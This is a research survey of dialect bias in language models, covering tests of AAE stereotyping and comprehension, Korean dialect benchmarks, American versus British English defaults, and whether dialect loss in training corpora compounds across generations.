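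According to Abdullah and Orji's summary of the results in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), most of the models associated AAE with more negative adjectives than any human stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists have recorded since the 1930s. The associations were more favourable when a prompt named the race. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training seems to have improved what the models wrote about African Americans without removing the negative associations with AAE.

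Later studies have found the same prejudice in newer models. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models on 260 sentences, each written in four varieties, using adjectives relevant to choosing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. All ten associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, did better than Standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer. A language model produced the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

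In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated AAE tweets worse, and the difference grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking job applicants. This increase was not consistent in other versions of Llama. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse, contrary to the earlier finding that open labels produced milder judgements.

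All of these studies use the same 2,019 pairs of tweets, so they are less independent than they appear. Kondapally and colleagues report that the people who assembled the pairs selected tweets with a 99.9% AAE score. Blodgett and colleagues' classifier gives its highest scores to messages full of distinctive words, so the results may not apply to AAE in ordinary spelling. Neither of the 2026 studies tested a closed model from that year.

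A model can also become more prejudiced as it gets better at understanding dialect. Abdullah and Orji report that Fleisig and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in 2024 and found that the newer model understood ten varieties of English better, but that stereotyping in its answers had risen by 18 percentage points. Better identification might even make prejudice easier, since a model can only associate a dialect with laziness if it distinguishes that dialect from others. Averaging comprehension and stereotyping into a single "dialect score" would have hidden both changes.

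Some measures mix them anyway. One trait in Kondapally and colleagues' study is incoherence, and a model might rate a tweet as incoherent because the model didn't understand it. A high rating on laziness is less likely to come from a failure to understand.

### The same problem in two dialects

A matched-pair test of understanding gives a model the same problem in standard and dialect wording. Both versions have the same correct answer, so researchers can count how often the model gets each one right without judging its style. The test does not measure how well the model handles the rest of the conversation.

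In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues introduced the ReDial benchmark, which Yang later modified. They hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 standard problems in AAE. Those who rewrote the programming problems had a background in computer science. A second AAE speaker checked that each version sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that it kept all the necessary information. In one mathematics problem, "How much money is John missing" became "How much money John be missin'".

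Lin and colleagues tested 13 models between September and December 2024. With a direct prompt, the models solved an average of 59.7% of the standard problems and 52.9% of the AAE ones, a gap of 6.8 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. These are some of the results:

| Model | Prompt | Standard | AAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | Direct | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
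| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Direct | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Step by step | 75.9% | 71.1% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Direct | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 |

The overall gaps vary widely by subject. On the planning problems, which ask for the shortest time in which someone could finish a set of steps, GPT-4o fell from 78.3% to 31.2% with the direct prompt. Planning makes up a fifth of the benchmark, so this drop accounts for about 9 points of the model's 11.6-point overall gap. When GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step, its planning gap shrank to 10 points, so its difficulty with AAE planning problems depended heavily on how it went about answering them.

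Llama 3.1 70B had a large gap in the opposite direction. It solved 76.7% of the mathematics problems in standard English and 89.3% in AAE with a direct prompt, but about the same proportion of each when told to reason step by step. The conversational AAE wording may have led the model to work through the problem before it answered. (The paper's results list these scores under logic, but the labels for logic and mathematics appear to be the wrong way round. Scores of exactly 76.7% and 89.3% are possible with the benchmark's 300 mathematics problems and impossible with its 362 logic problems.)

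Other errors were misunderstandings. In the programming problems, the model has to give its function a particular name. When an AAE version read *you gon' write a python function, python_function*, GPT-4o took it as a general statement and missed the instruction about the name. A function with the wrong name can fail its automatic tests even if the code works. Such errors might explain part of the result for Phi-3 Small, a Microsoft model whose programming score fell from 61.5% to 25.2%.

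Lin and colleagues also told models to restate each problem in standard English before solving it. This generally improved scores on both the AAE and standard English versions, but AAE scores with this step were still lower than standard English scores without it.

Some matched-pair tests have no correct answer and measure only consistency. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* had models label AAE and standard versions of tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Llama 3.1 70B gave both versions the same label only 47% of the time. But the study also translated each standard version back into AAE, and its figures imply that Llama gave the two AAE versions the same label only about 53% of the time, so most of its inconsistency would have occurred without any change of dialect. Gemma 3 gave the two AAE versions the same label about 97% of the time and the AAE and standard versions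 the same label 85% of the time, which is much better evidence of an effect of dialect.

### The 2026 rerun

Yang ran a modified ReDial on eight models, six of them newer than any in the original study, with and without step-by-step reasoning. All 16 comparisons favoured the standard problems:

| Model | Standard, with reasoning | AAE, with reasoning | Gap in points | Gap without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
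| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3, larger model | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 3.3 |

The 16 gaps average 3.4 points. Yang's paper gives a different figure, an average accuracy loss of 3.09 points, from a separate experiment on nine open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. That experiment did not include GPT-5.5, whose gap with reasoning is also 3.09 points by coincidence.

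In the experiment on the nine small models, Yang compared AAE with other ways of changing the text, such as deleting characters at random or translating it. None of these other changes lowered the models' scores by more than 1.23 points, even though deleting 15% of the characters raised perplexity more than switching to AAE did. Text can therefore be harder to predict than AAE and still cause fewer wrong answers.

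An average gap of 6.8 points in 2024 and 3.4 points in 2026 looks like an improvement by half. The two studies differ in too many ways to support that conclusion, and one model shows how much the differences matter. Llama 3.1 70B is in both studies, and its parameters did not change between them:

| Llama 3.1 70B | Gap in 2024 | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Without step-by-step instructions | 6.4 | 2.9 |

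The gap without step-by-step instructions shrank by more than half, so a change of method can produce all of the apparent improvement. The direct prompt used in 2024 let the model reason if it usually answered that way, whereas Yang's version explicitly told models not to reason.

Yang also removed 16 duplicates, reworded instructions, corrected some problems and required answers to planning problems to be expressed in seconds. This last change made the planning problems much harder. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B solved 0.9% of them in either variety. A model that scores this low in standard English can hardly do worse in AAE, so these problems pull the average gap towards zero. The paper describes the modified problems as multiple-choice, but guessing would have produced much higher scores, which suggests that at least the planning problems required a written answer.

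The benchmark, including the AAE versions, has also been public since 2024. If a later model was trained on both versions of a problem and the answer, its gap could shrink even if it understands AAE no better.

Even with an unchanged benchmark, 1,200 pairs are too few to detect small improvements. Suppose a model gets one version right and the other wrong in 10% of pairs. The margin of error on the gap between its scores on the two versions is about 1.8 points either way. For the difference between two such models' gaps, it is about 2.5 points, so a fall from 4 points to 3 could easily be noise.

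The choice of scale matters here, as it does for perplexity. The gap fell from 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning to 3.1 for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. But the proportional gap grew, since AAE wording increased GPT-4o's errors by about a quarter, from 17.4% to 21.6%, and GPT-5.5's by about a third, from 8.9% to 12.0%. An AAE speaker would probably still find GPT-5.5 more useful, because it made far fewer errors in AAE than GPT-4o.

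For a clean comparison, researchers would run both generations of models on the same problems with the same prompts. That is still possible for open models, which anyone can download. Researchers would also need new pairs that no developer could have trained on, and enough of them to measure a change of one or two points.

### Text by speakers and text by rules

Hiring speakers to rewrite problems is slow and expensive. Multi-VALUE, which Yang used in the perplexity tests, applies rules to standard text instead. One rule might delete the copula, and another might turn *any* into *no* in a negative sentence. A researcher can choose how many of the possible changes to make.

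Lin and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the standard ReDial problems, making none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the possible changes, and tested five models on the results. Scores generally fell as the number of changes rose. This is good evidence that AAE grammar itself causes errors, because Multi-VALUE's rules changed only the grammar. Even with every change made, four of the five models lost less accuracy than they did on the speakers' versions, while Phi-3 Mini did worse on the rule-made text.

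Lin and colleagues conclude that rules miss much of how people use a dialect. For example, *up* was one of the words that best distinguished the AAE versions, because speakers had replaced phrases such as "encode the answer" with *wrap it up*. The frequency of such distinguishing words in a problem predicted GPT-4o's losses slightly better than the frequency of 12 textbook AAE features did, though neither was a strong predictor (rank correlations of −0.32 and −0.26).

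The speakers may also have changed more than the dialect. One standard programming problem is a terse description followed by two examples. The AAE version includes the lines *Aight, Listen. Say you got a list of numbers yeah?* and explains each example in a friendly tone. A chatty version in standard English might also have lowered scores. To separate dialect from tone, researchers could have the same people write each problem in both AAE and casual standard English.

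*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites this work for the claim that text generated by rules underestimates the effects of real dialect. In this test, the claim holds for most models' accuracy, but it may not hold for prediction. In Yang's perplexity tests, the gap was larger for rule-generated AAE than for the speakers' ReDial versions, although the underlying texts were different.

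A test with rule-made text can therefore show that a particular construction causes errors. It also takes little enough work to repeat with new problems for each model generation, which avoids reusing problems that models may have seen. It cannot show how well a model serves AAE speakers, since none of them wrote the text. Speaker-written pairs are better for that purpose, but they don't show which part of the wording lowered accuracy. They are also somewhat artificial, because few people would write a formal logic puzzle in AAE outside a paid task. Tweets are more natural, but they don't come with correct answers.

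### KoDialectBench

*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) introduces KoDialectBench, which tests understanding, identification and writing of Korean dialects separately. The benchmark has 200 sentences from recorded conversations in each of five regions: Gangwon, Gyeongsang, Jeolla, Chungcheong and Jeju. In the understanding test, a model translates a dialect sentence into standard Korean. In the identification test, it chooses which of the five regions a sentence comes from. In the writing test, it turns a standard sentence into the dialect of a given region.

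The Korean agency that supplies the recordings forbids others to redistribute them, so developers have an incentive to train on synthetic dialect text that they can make themselves. Han wanted to know how much of the benefit of real data such text provides, and measured it as

recovery = (score with synthetic data − original score) / (score with real data − original score)

A recovery of 0% means that synthetic training did nothing, and 100% means that it worked as well as real data. Han started from Qwen3.8-27B, trained one copy on 8,600 real examples and others on synthetic ones. To make the synthetic examples, a program replaced standard words and endings with regional markers, which are forms typical of a dialect. The best of the synthetic models trained on 26,600 examples:

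| Measure | Original model | Synthetic data | Real data | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: similarity to the correct translation | 50.7 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 63.7% |
| Identifying: correct region | 24.7% | 74.6% | 79.4% | 91.2% |
| Writing: similarity to a person's dialect sentence | 45.2 | 59.0 | 64.2 | 72.4% |
| Writing: dialectness | 0.034 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 92.3% |
| Writing: region match | 0.103 | 0.688 | 0.593 | 119.3% |

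The similarity scores range from 0 to 100 and reflect how many short character sequences two texts share. Dialectness reflects how many words in the output carry a marker from a list, and region match reflects whether those markers belong to the right region.

Identification rose by 11 percentage points when the synthetic examples increased from 8,600 to 26,600, but understanding did not change. The model with more examples also trained for longer, so the improvement may not be due to the data alone, but it still clearly shows that one kind of competence can improve without another. The result for understanding also depends on the measure, and recovery is only about 42% when an exact match with the correct translation is required.

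The region-match score is implausible, because it implies that the model learned better from imitation dialect than from real dialect. Han traced the problem to the marker list. In all five regions, every marker on the list was a form that the program could insert into the training data. The score therefore measured how well the model had learned the program's forms.

### When the test shares a word list with the training data

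To confirm this explanation, Han withheld 20% of the markers from the program, generated new training data, and trained another model on 8,600 examples. Han then compared it with a model that had trained on the same number of examples made with the full list. For both, the dialectness and region-match scores counted only the withheld markers:

| Measure | Recovery, program had all markers | Recovery, 20% withheld |
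|---|---|---|
| Dialectness, withheld markers | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Region match, withheld markers | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Understanding | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Writing, similarity to a person's sentence | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The 91.8% here and the 92.3% in the previous table are for different models and use different marker lists. A second model trained on a separate sample of restricted data had a dialectness recovery of 8.4%, so the collapse is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The small increases in the other three measures are no larger than the differences between two models that Han trained the same way from different random starting points.

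The low score reflects a real limitation of the model, which rarely produced dialect words that the program had never shown it. The high score does not measure how well the model handles Korean dialect in general.

In another experiment, Han varied only the marker list, keeping the best synthetic model and its output the same. With lists of equal size, the typical dialectness recovery was 84.8% when the program could produce every marker on the list, 32.8% when it could produce half of them, and −54.8% when it could produce none. A negative value means that the model scored below the original model. The negative estimate is very imprecise because even the model trained on real data scored only slightly above the original on those lists. Still, the overall pattern shows that the same model can appear to succeed or fail depending on the list.

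A model can get a fairly high similarity score for writing by changing very little, because people's dialect sentences share most of their characters with the standard originals. The model trained with 20% of the markers withheld kept more of each original sentence than the one trained with the full list, so its slightly higher score may reflect more copying rather than a better command of the dialect. The score also penalises valid dialect forms that the reference sentence doesn't use. Judgements by speakers could settle the matter, but Han did not collect any. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, ThakiCloud, and all its results come from one base model.

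Han also reports a more basic mistake, in which the software that ran the trained models at first silently ignored the training, so the "trained" model gave exactly the same probabilities as the original. Researchers who track progress across model generations should check that they are testing the intended model.

Shared lists could easily affect measurements of AAE. Suppose a developer uses Blodgett and colleagues' classifier to find more AAE pages for its next corpus, and an auditor then uses the same classifier to count the AAE in it. The count would rise even if most of the new pages were lists of rappers. Likewise, a model trained on Multi-VALUE text might improve on a Multi-VALUE test without getting better at understanding AAE speakers. An auditor can guard against this by setting aside part of the word list or rules before anyone builds the training data, or by taking test items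 from an independent source such as a published dialect dictionary. Neither is possible unless the developer discloses how it selected or generated its dialect text.

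## Whether less dialect text means a less able model

A dialect's share of the training text affects a model's competence in it, but other factors do too. A model that had never read any AAE could hardly write it, yet in several experiments competence has changed without a matching change in the amount of dialect text. An auditor who finds that AAE's share of a corpus has halved therefore can't be sure that the next model will be worse at AAE, and poor test results aren't proof that a model's corpus contained little of it.

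### From the corpus to the model's writing

The assumed causal chain runs from exposure through tokenization and prediction to generation. Exposure is the amount of dialect in the training text. Tokenization tends to split rare spellings into more pieces. In prediction, the model gives rare forms a lower probability. In generation, a chatbot chooses its words using those probabilities, so rare forms seldom appear in its answers.

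Transfer from the standard variety can weaken the chain at the start. AAE shares most of its words and much of its grammar with Standard American English, so a model also learns about AAE from standard text. As a simplified model, suppose that competence depends on an effective amount of training text

E = D + τS

where D is the number of dialect documents, S is the number of standard ones, and τ is the fraction of a dialect document that each standard document is worth. In a corpus of a billion documents with a million in AAE, halving the AAE reduces E by about 5% if τ is 0.01, but by about 45% if τ is 0.0001.

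The right value of τ probably differs between features. A model can learn a lot about what *runnin* means from standard text, but almost nothing about habitual "be". The same cut in AAE text could therefore leave a model's results unchanged on most AAE sentences but make them much worse on the few that depend on a distinctive construction.

Model size and post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, can weaken the chain further along.

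### American and British English

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) traces American and British English all the way from training corpora to language models. British English is in a much stronger position than AAE because it has its own dictionaries, publishers and newspapers. It is also easier to measure, because many British forms have an exact American counterpart.

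The researchers compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, of which 1,538 differ in spelling (*color*, *colour*) and 275 in vocabulary (*elevator*, *lift*). For each pair, they divided the number of times the American form appears in a corpus by the total for both forms.

They also built a program called DiAlign to classify whole passages. It looks up each sequence of two to five words in Google Books and computes

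log₂(frequency in American books / frequency in British books)

Positive values are evidence for American English and negative ones for British. DiAlign weights these values, adds up each side, and picks the dialect with the larger total. It classified 93% of 1,500 news passages correctly, although half were from HuffPost and half from the BBC, which differ in subject matter as well as dialect.

All six pretraining corpora contained more American than British English. The American share ranged from 73% (Wikipedia) to 87% (BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels) for spelling, and from 61% to 75% for vocabulary. DiAlign classified 72% to 80% of sampled documents as American. The vocabulary figures are the least reliable because the count ignores meaning, so an American who writes about a flat tire adds to the British total for *flat*.

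The 21 post-training datasets contained 28.9 million of the listed forms, 76% of them American. The proportion ranged from 65% to 90%.

Eight of the nine tokenizers tested used more tokens for British spellings than for American ones, and all nine used more for British vocabulary. Velvet, an Italian model, used slightly fewer for British spellings, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's tokenizer averaged 2.77 tokens for British spellings and 2.65 for American ones. In vocabulary pairs, it averaged 2.57 for British words and 2.21 for American ones.

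**Prediction.** Nayeem and Rafiei put the paired words into otherwise identical sentences, such as *The word is colour*, and measured the loss with ten model checkpoints, or saved versions. These were the base and post-trained versions of five models. In the main comparison, they used only spelling pairs for which both sentences had the same number of tokens. The British version had the higher average loss in every model:

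| Model | Gap in nats per token, base | Gap, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.303 | 0.420 |

Even a competent model can show these gaps. The sentences are about seven tokens long, so a gap of 0.2 nats per token is about 1.4 nats per sentence, which makes the American version about four times as probable. In a corpus where 75% to 80% of the spellings are American, they are three or four times as common as the British ones. Most of the base models therefore behave roughly as if they had learned how common each spelling is. Nothing in *The word is* suggests a British writer, so it is reasonable for a model to give *color* a higher probability there. A better test of competence would put the word in a passage that is already in British English.

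The paper reports that the British version had the higher loss in 100.0% of the sentence pairs for all ten checkpoints. This is odd because the corpora are less one-sided, and pairs such as *catalog* and *catalogue* are fairly balanced. Selecting pairs with equal token counts may have removed most of the exceptions.

**Generation.** The researchers gave ten models 300 search-engine questions and 300 questions from Reddit, and requested 50-word answers in either "English" or "British English (en-GB)". The table gives the percentage of answers that DiAlign classified as American for six of the models:

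| Model | Search, English | Search, British English | Reddit, English | Reddit, British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 45.3% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7% | 42.3% | 73.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 47.3% | 69.0% | 30.0% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 67.0% |
| Velvet 2B | 72.9% | 69.3% | 71.0% | 67.7% |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.7% | 66.0% | 66.0% | 63.3% |

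When the prompt said only "English", the output of all ten models was between 66% and 79% American, close to the range for the corpora. Asking for British English lowered the American percentage by 24 to 42 points in the seven larger models, but by only 3 to 8 points in the three smallest. Models that default to American English at similar rates can therefore differ greatly in their ability to write another variety on request.

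The percentages that remain after the request are harder to interpret because DiAlign may classify some British answers as American, especially on American subjects, and the study does not include British people's answers to the same questions for comparison. The models were also at least a year old by the time of the study, and newer ones may follow the request more closely.

### Does each stage cause the next?

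A preference for American English at every stage could arise because each stage influences the next, or because all the stages share a common cause. Americans write a large part of the English-language web, which could separately affect the text used to build tokenizers, the text in pretraining corpora and the habits of the people who write post-training examples. If so, a developer could balance the pretraining corpus and still get a model that writes American English by default.

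The study also doesn't match the models with the corpora they were trained on. All six corpora lean American, with no balanced or mostly British corpus for comparison. The results therefore can't show whether a less American corpus would produce a less American model.

Some results suggest that tokenization is only weakly linked to how well a model handles a dialect. Velvet's tokenizer does not disadvantage British spellings, yet about 72% of the model's answers were American by default. The StableLM and Llama 3.3 tokenizers split nearly all the listed words the same way, but Llama responded to the request for British English much more than StableLM did. Yang's test with single characters also suggested that the way a model splits its input is not the main reason it has difficulty with AAE.

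Post-training is a stronger candidate, because the prediction gap was larger after post-training in all five models. But the post-training datasets were about as American as the pretraining corpora, so the gap may have grown for another reason. For example, post-training may make a model more confident in general, which would widen a preference it already has. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that separating the causes would require experiments, such as retraining a model on rebalanced text, replacing its tokenizer or changing only its post-training.

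### Similarity to the standard variety

Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, looked for factors that predict how well software handles a dialect. They tested translation systems on 30 dialects and speech recognition systems on 33, each set drawn from seven languages, and compared the results with facts about the dialects and their speakers.

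Performance correlated most consistently with how similar a dialect's vocabulary was to that of the best-performing variety of the same language. The correlation was 0.48 for translation from English into the dialect and 0.69 for translation from the dialect into English. For speech recognition, it was 0.70 in multilingual systems and 0.57 in systems built or adapted for one language. Population and total national wealth did not correlate significantly with performance. Higher income per person correlated with slightly better translation into English (0.31) but worse speech recognition in the multilingual systems (0.44).

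Transfer would produce this pattern if the systems had learned mostly from standard varieties. However, Kantharuban and colleagues did not measure how much dialect the training data contained. Also, 16 of the 30 dialects in the translation test were Arabic, so the pattern may be less general than the number of languages suggests.

Srivastava and Chiang give more direct evidence of transfer in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026). They continued training Llama 2 7B on German, Italian and Arabic web pages, nearly all in the standard variety. They left the pages unchanged in some runs and altered them in others, for example by changing random letters. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations for standard examples only, and tested them on dialect.

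For German dialects, accuracy at identifying what users wanted rose from 61.1% to 65.4% after training on unaltered web pages, and to 71.2% after training on pages with random letter changes. Over nine tasks and five kinds of training text, dialect scores improved in 43 of 45 comparisons, by an average of 3.0 points. The researchers did not add any dialect text, though the web pages may have contained a little by accident.

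One kind of alteration, taken from *DialUp!* (2025), imitates regular sound differences between a standard variety and its dialects. It did worse than random letter changes on eight of the nine tasks. The models apparently benefited from learning to cope with unfamiliar spellings, whether or not those spellings resembled a real dialect.

Spelling may also help explain a result in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025), which took systems trained on standard German and tested them on written and spoken Bavarian. The text systems were much better than the speech systems on standard German, but the speech systems mostly did better on Bavarian.

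### Experiments that vary the dialect text

Kantharuban and colleagues directly tested the link between the amount of dialect text and a model's ability. They trained copies of two translation systems, OpusMT and NLLB, on 30 different amounts of data. The same amount of text had different effects depending on the system and the task. Vernacular Malay data improved OpusMT quickly but NLLB only slightly. Low German data helped OpusMT translate into English, but its translations into Low German remained poor.

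Two studies found clearer benefits, but in each the training and test data came from the same source. In *VALUE* (2022), a small model usually did best on language-understanding tasks after training on both standard text and a version of it converted to AAE by rules. The same rules produced the AAE test items. *DialectLLM* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on generated dialogues in English dialects. Accuracy on the first turn of a response-completion test rose from 47% with 1.2% of the available training examples to 93% with 10%. The training and test sets had different seed words, but the same system generated both, so the model may have learned that system's version of the dialects. Han's Korean experiment showed how much a shared source can inflate a score.

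Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, varied the kind of dialect text as well as the amount. They continued the training of nine models on text from Québec, normally 30 million tokens per run. The formal text consisted of literature, news and Wikipedia articles, and the informal text was mostly forum and social media posts. One test asked models to choose the meaning of a Québec expression from ten options. These are the scores, out of 100, for CroissantLLM, a small French-English model:

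| Additional training text | Score on Québec expressions |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Formal only | 35.7 |
| Half formal, half informal | 33.7 |
| Half formal, half informal, 60 million tokens | 33.8 |
| Informal only | 28.2 |
| Full mixture | 33.7 |
| Full mixture without literature | 28.3 |
| Full mixture without Wikipedia | 33.8 |

Doubling the amount of text made almost no difference to the score, while changing the kind of text moved it by more than seven points. An auditor who counted text by its origin would have recorded the text in every run as 100% Québec French.

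Informal text lowered the scores of the other eight models by 3 to 8 points, although it improved their understanding of standard French expressions. The researchers suggest that the older literary works contain more of the traditional expressions in the test. A test of current slang might well have favoured the forum posts.

Most models other than CroissantLLM benefited little, and the two that scored highest before the additional training got slightly worse even with formal text. Before that training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 30.2 and the largest 39.1, a bigger difference than any model's gain from the Québec text. Much of this difference is probably due to size, because models in one family usually share most of their training data.

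Khan and colleagues also warn against using perplexity to judge dialect training. Removing literature gave CroissantLLM its lowest perplexity on Québec text (10.5, compared with 15.9 for the full mixture) but nearly its lowest score on expressions. They explain that removing literature made the held-out text simpler, which implies that the held-out text changed along with the training text. If so, the two perplexities are not comparable, and the result is weaker evidence against perplexity than it appears.

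All of these experiments started from a trained model and added a little text. Khan and colleagues also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, a method that may underestimate the benefit for larger models. None of the experiments varied the share of dialect in a full pretraining corpus, which is what auditors measure.

### When only one quantity is known

If an auditor knows only the corpus, the number of dialect words is a better guide than their share, since corpora differ in size. The most useful count is of constructions that the standard variety lacks, because a model can learn little about them from standard text. For example, a model trained on a corpus with almost no examples of habitual "be" will probably handle it badly. A moderate fall in the overall AAE share is not enough to predict that the next model will handle AAE badly, particularly if that model is larger or has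 different post-training.

If only the model is available, its competence is weak evidence of what the corpus contains. Dunn and colleagues used their perplexity scores to suggest where the training text for OPT and BLOOM came from. By that reasoning, BLOOM's corpus would contain more English from Mongolia than from Australia, which is hard to believe.

A narrower inference may work for interchangeable forms, such as *color* and *colour*. If a base model's total losses on two otherwise identical neutral sentences differ by *g* nats, e^*g* is a rough estimate of how much more common one form was in the training text. Researchers could check the method on models with public corpora, such as Olmo 3. It would be less useful for AAE, because few AAE constructions have a standard counterpart of the same length and meaning, and the ratio between two forms does not measure a dialect's share of the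 text.

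## What it would mean for dialect loss to compound

Dialect erasure compounds when a loss in one generation causes a further loss in the next. A dialect's share of training corpora can also fall several times in a row without any one loss causing the next. Zaghouani describes a compounding process called "prestige drift", in which standard forms replace dialect forms as software repeatedly processes a text. Each change may be too small to notice, but they add up over the life of a project. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. To test the idea, a researcher first has to define a generation and decide what would count as one loss causing another.

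### Three meanings of "generation"

A corpus generation is one release in a line of corpora built for the same purpose. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the documentation for its open corpus of that name, lists five versions between April 2024 and July 2025, each containing almost all the text of the one before. The latest added six crawls from 2025, which make up about 6% of its 18.5 trillion tokens. Even if those crawls had contained no AAE, AAE's share of the corpus would have fallen only slightly, for example from 0.030% to 0.028%. Another version restored about 400 billion tokens that a processing fault had left out, so a change in dialect share between versions could also come from a repair. FineWeb labels every document with its crawl, so an auditor could compare single crawls and would learn more than by comparing whole versions.

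A model generation is one release in a line of models, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. A new model can depend on its predecessor even if it doesn't learn from text the predecessor wrote. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report quotes Meta as saying that it used Llama 2 to help build the classifiers that selected text for Llama 3.

In a recursive experiment, a generation is one round of training, after which the model writes text for the next round. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of gender bias in short biographies, uses two versions. In one, each round trains a newly initialised model on the previous model's text, so a bias can pass between rounds only through the text. In the other, the same model keeps training on its own output, so a bias can also build up in its parameters. The original human-written training set has 27,752 biographies, or about two million tokens. Five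 rounds on that scale do not correspond to five commercial releases, each of which may use newly crawled text, a larger model and different post-training.

### Are C4 and FineWeb two generations?

In their audit, Deas and colleagues found that AAE made up 0.07% of C4 and 0.03% of FineWeb, which came out several years later. Someone who treated the two corpora as successive generations would conclude that AAE's share had fallen by more than half.

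However, different people built C4 and FineWeb, and FineWeb's developers did not start from C4. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains that C4 contains pages from a single crawl in April 2019, while the first version of FineWeb drew on 96 crawls, including that one. An AAE page that C4's block list had removed was therefore still available to FineWeb's developers, so the absence of such pages from C4 did not lower the AAE share in FineWeb.

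The two corpora are still related. Penedo and colleagues tested several of C4's filtering rules on the April 2019 crawl and adopted most of them, such as removing very short pages. The rules they describe adopting do not include the block list. According to Hugging Face, they also avoided toxicity classifiers and filters that compare pages with a reference source such as Wikipedia, because such filters are known to remove text in some dialects disproportionately.

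FineWeb's lower measured share is therefore surprising. It may be lower because FineWeb's developers added rules against pages that look like lists, a common source of false detections by the AAE classifier. Native-speaker judgements of FineWeb would settle the question, but nobody has published any.

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) shows how different such corpora can be. Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model to tell whether a text came from C4 or FineWeb, and it was right 88% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time on the same task, where chance would give 50%. Mansour and Heckel attribute the differences between corpora to how developers process and filter text. The crawl dates may also have helped distinguish this pair, since C4's text comes from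 one month and FineWeb's from more than a decade.

An auditor could use parts of FineWeb to separate the two influences. Its April 2019 pages, less than 1% of the corpus, come from the same crawl as C4, so comparing them with C4 would show the effect of processing. Comparing those pages with FineWeb's April 2025 pages would show change over time under broadly the same processing.

Other pairs are more closely related. Dolma includes C4, so that part of Dolma lacks whatever C4's filters removed. FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb by the same developers, so it is a second filtering of the same text rather than a later generation. Olmo-mix replaced Dolma at the same laboratory and for the same purpose, so these two are successive corpus generations. Comparing them is still not fair, because the laboratory also changed its sources and methods.

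### Losses that do not compound

The simplest loss happens once, at a single filter. For example, C4's block list removed AAE text, but we can't predict from that removal alone how later filters or corpora will affect the dialect.

If developers apply the same filter to new pages every year, the loss recurs but does not compound. Suppose 0.1% of what people post is in AAE and the filter halves that share. AAE then makes up 0.05% of each year's corpus, because people keep posting in it at the same rate.

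Refiltering the same stock of pages is different because nobody replaces the lost pages. If each new filter halves the AAE share of the pages that remain, the share falls from 0.05% to 0.025% and then to 0.0125%. These losses multiply like compound interest, but the first does not cause the second, because the second filter would have halved the share anyway. Each further loss also usually requires a different filter or threshold, since most filters give the same page the same score every time and running one again at the same threshold removes nothing more.

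Real corpora mix new text with text from earlier crawls, because old pages stay online. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest, they removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. Much of what a crawler collects this year may therefore be text that was already screened for earlier corpora.

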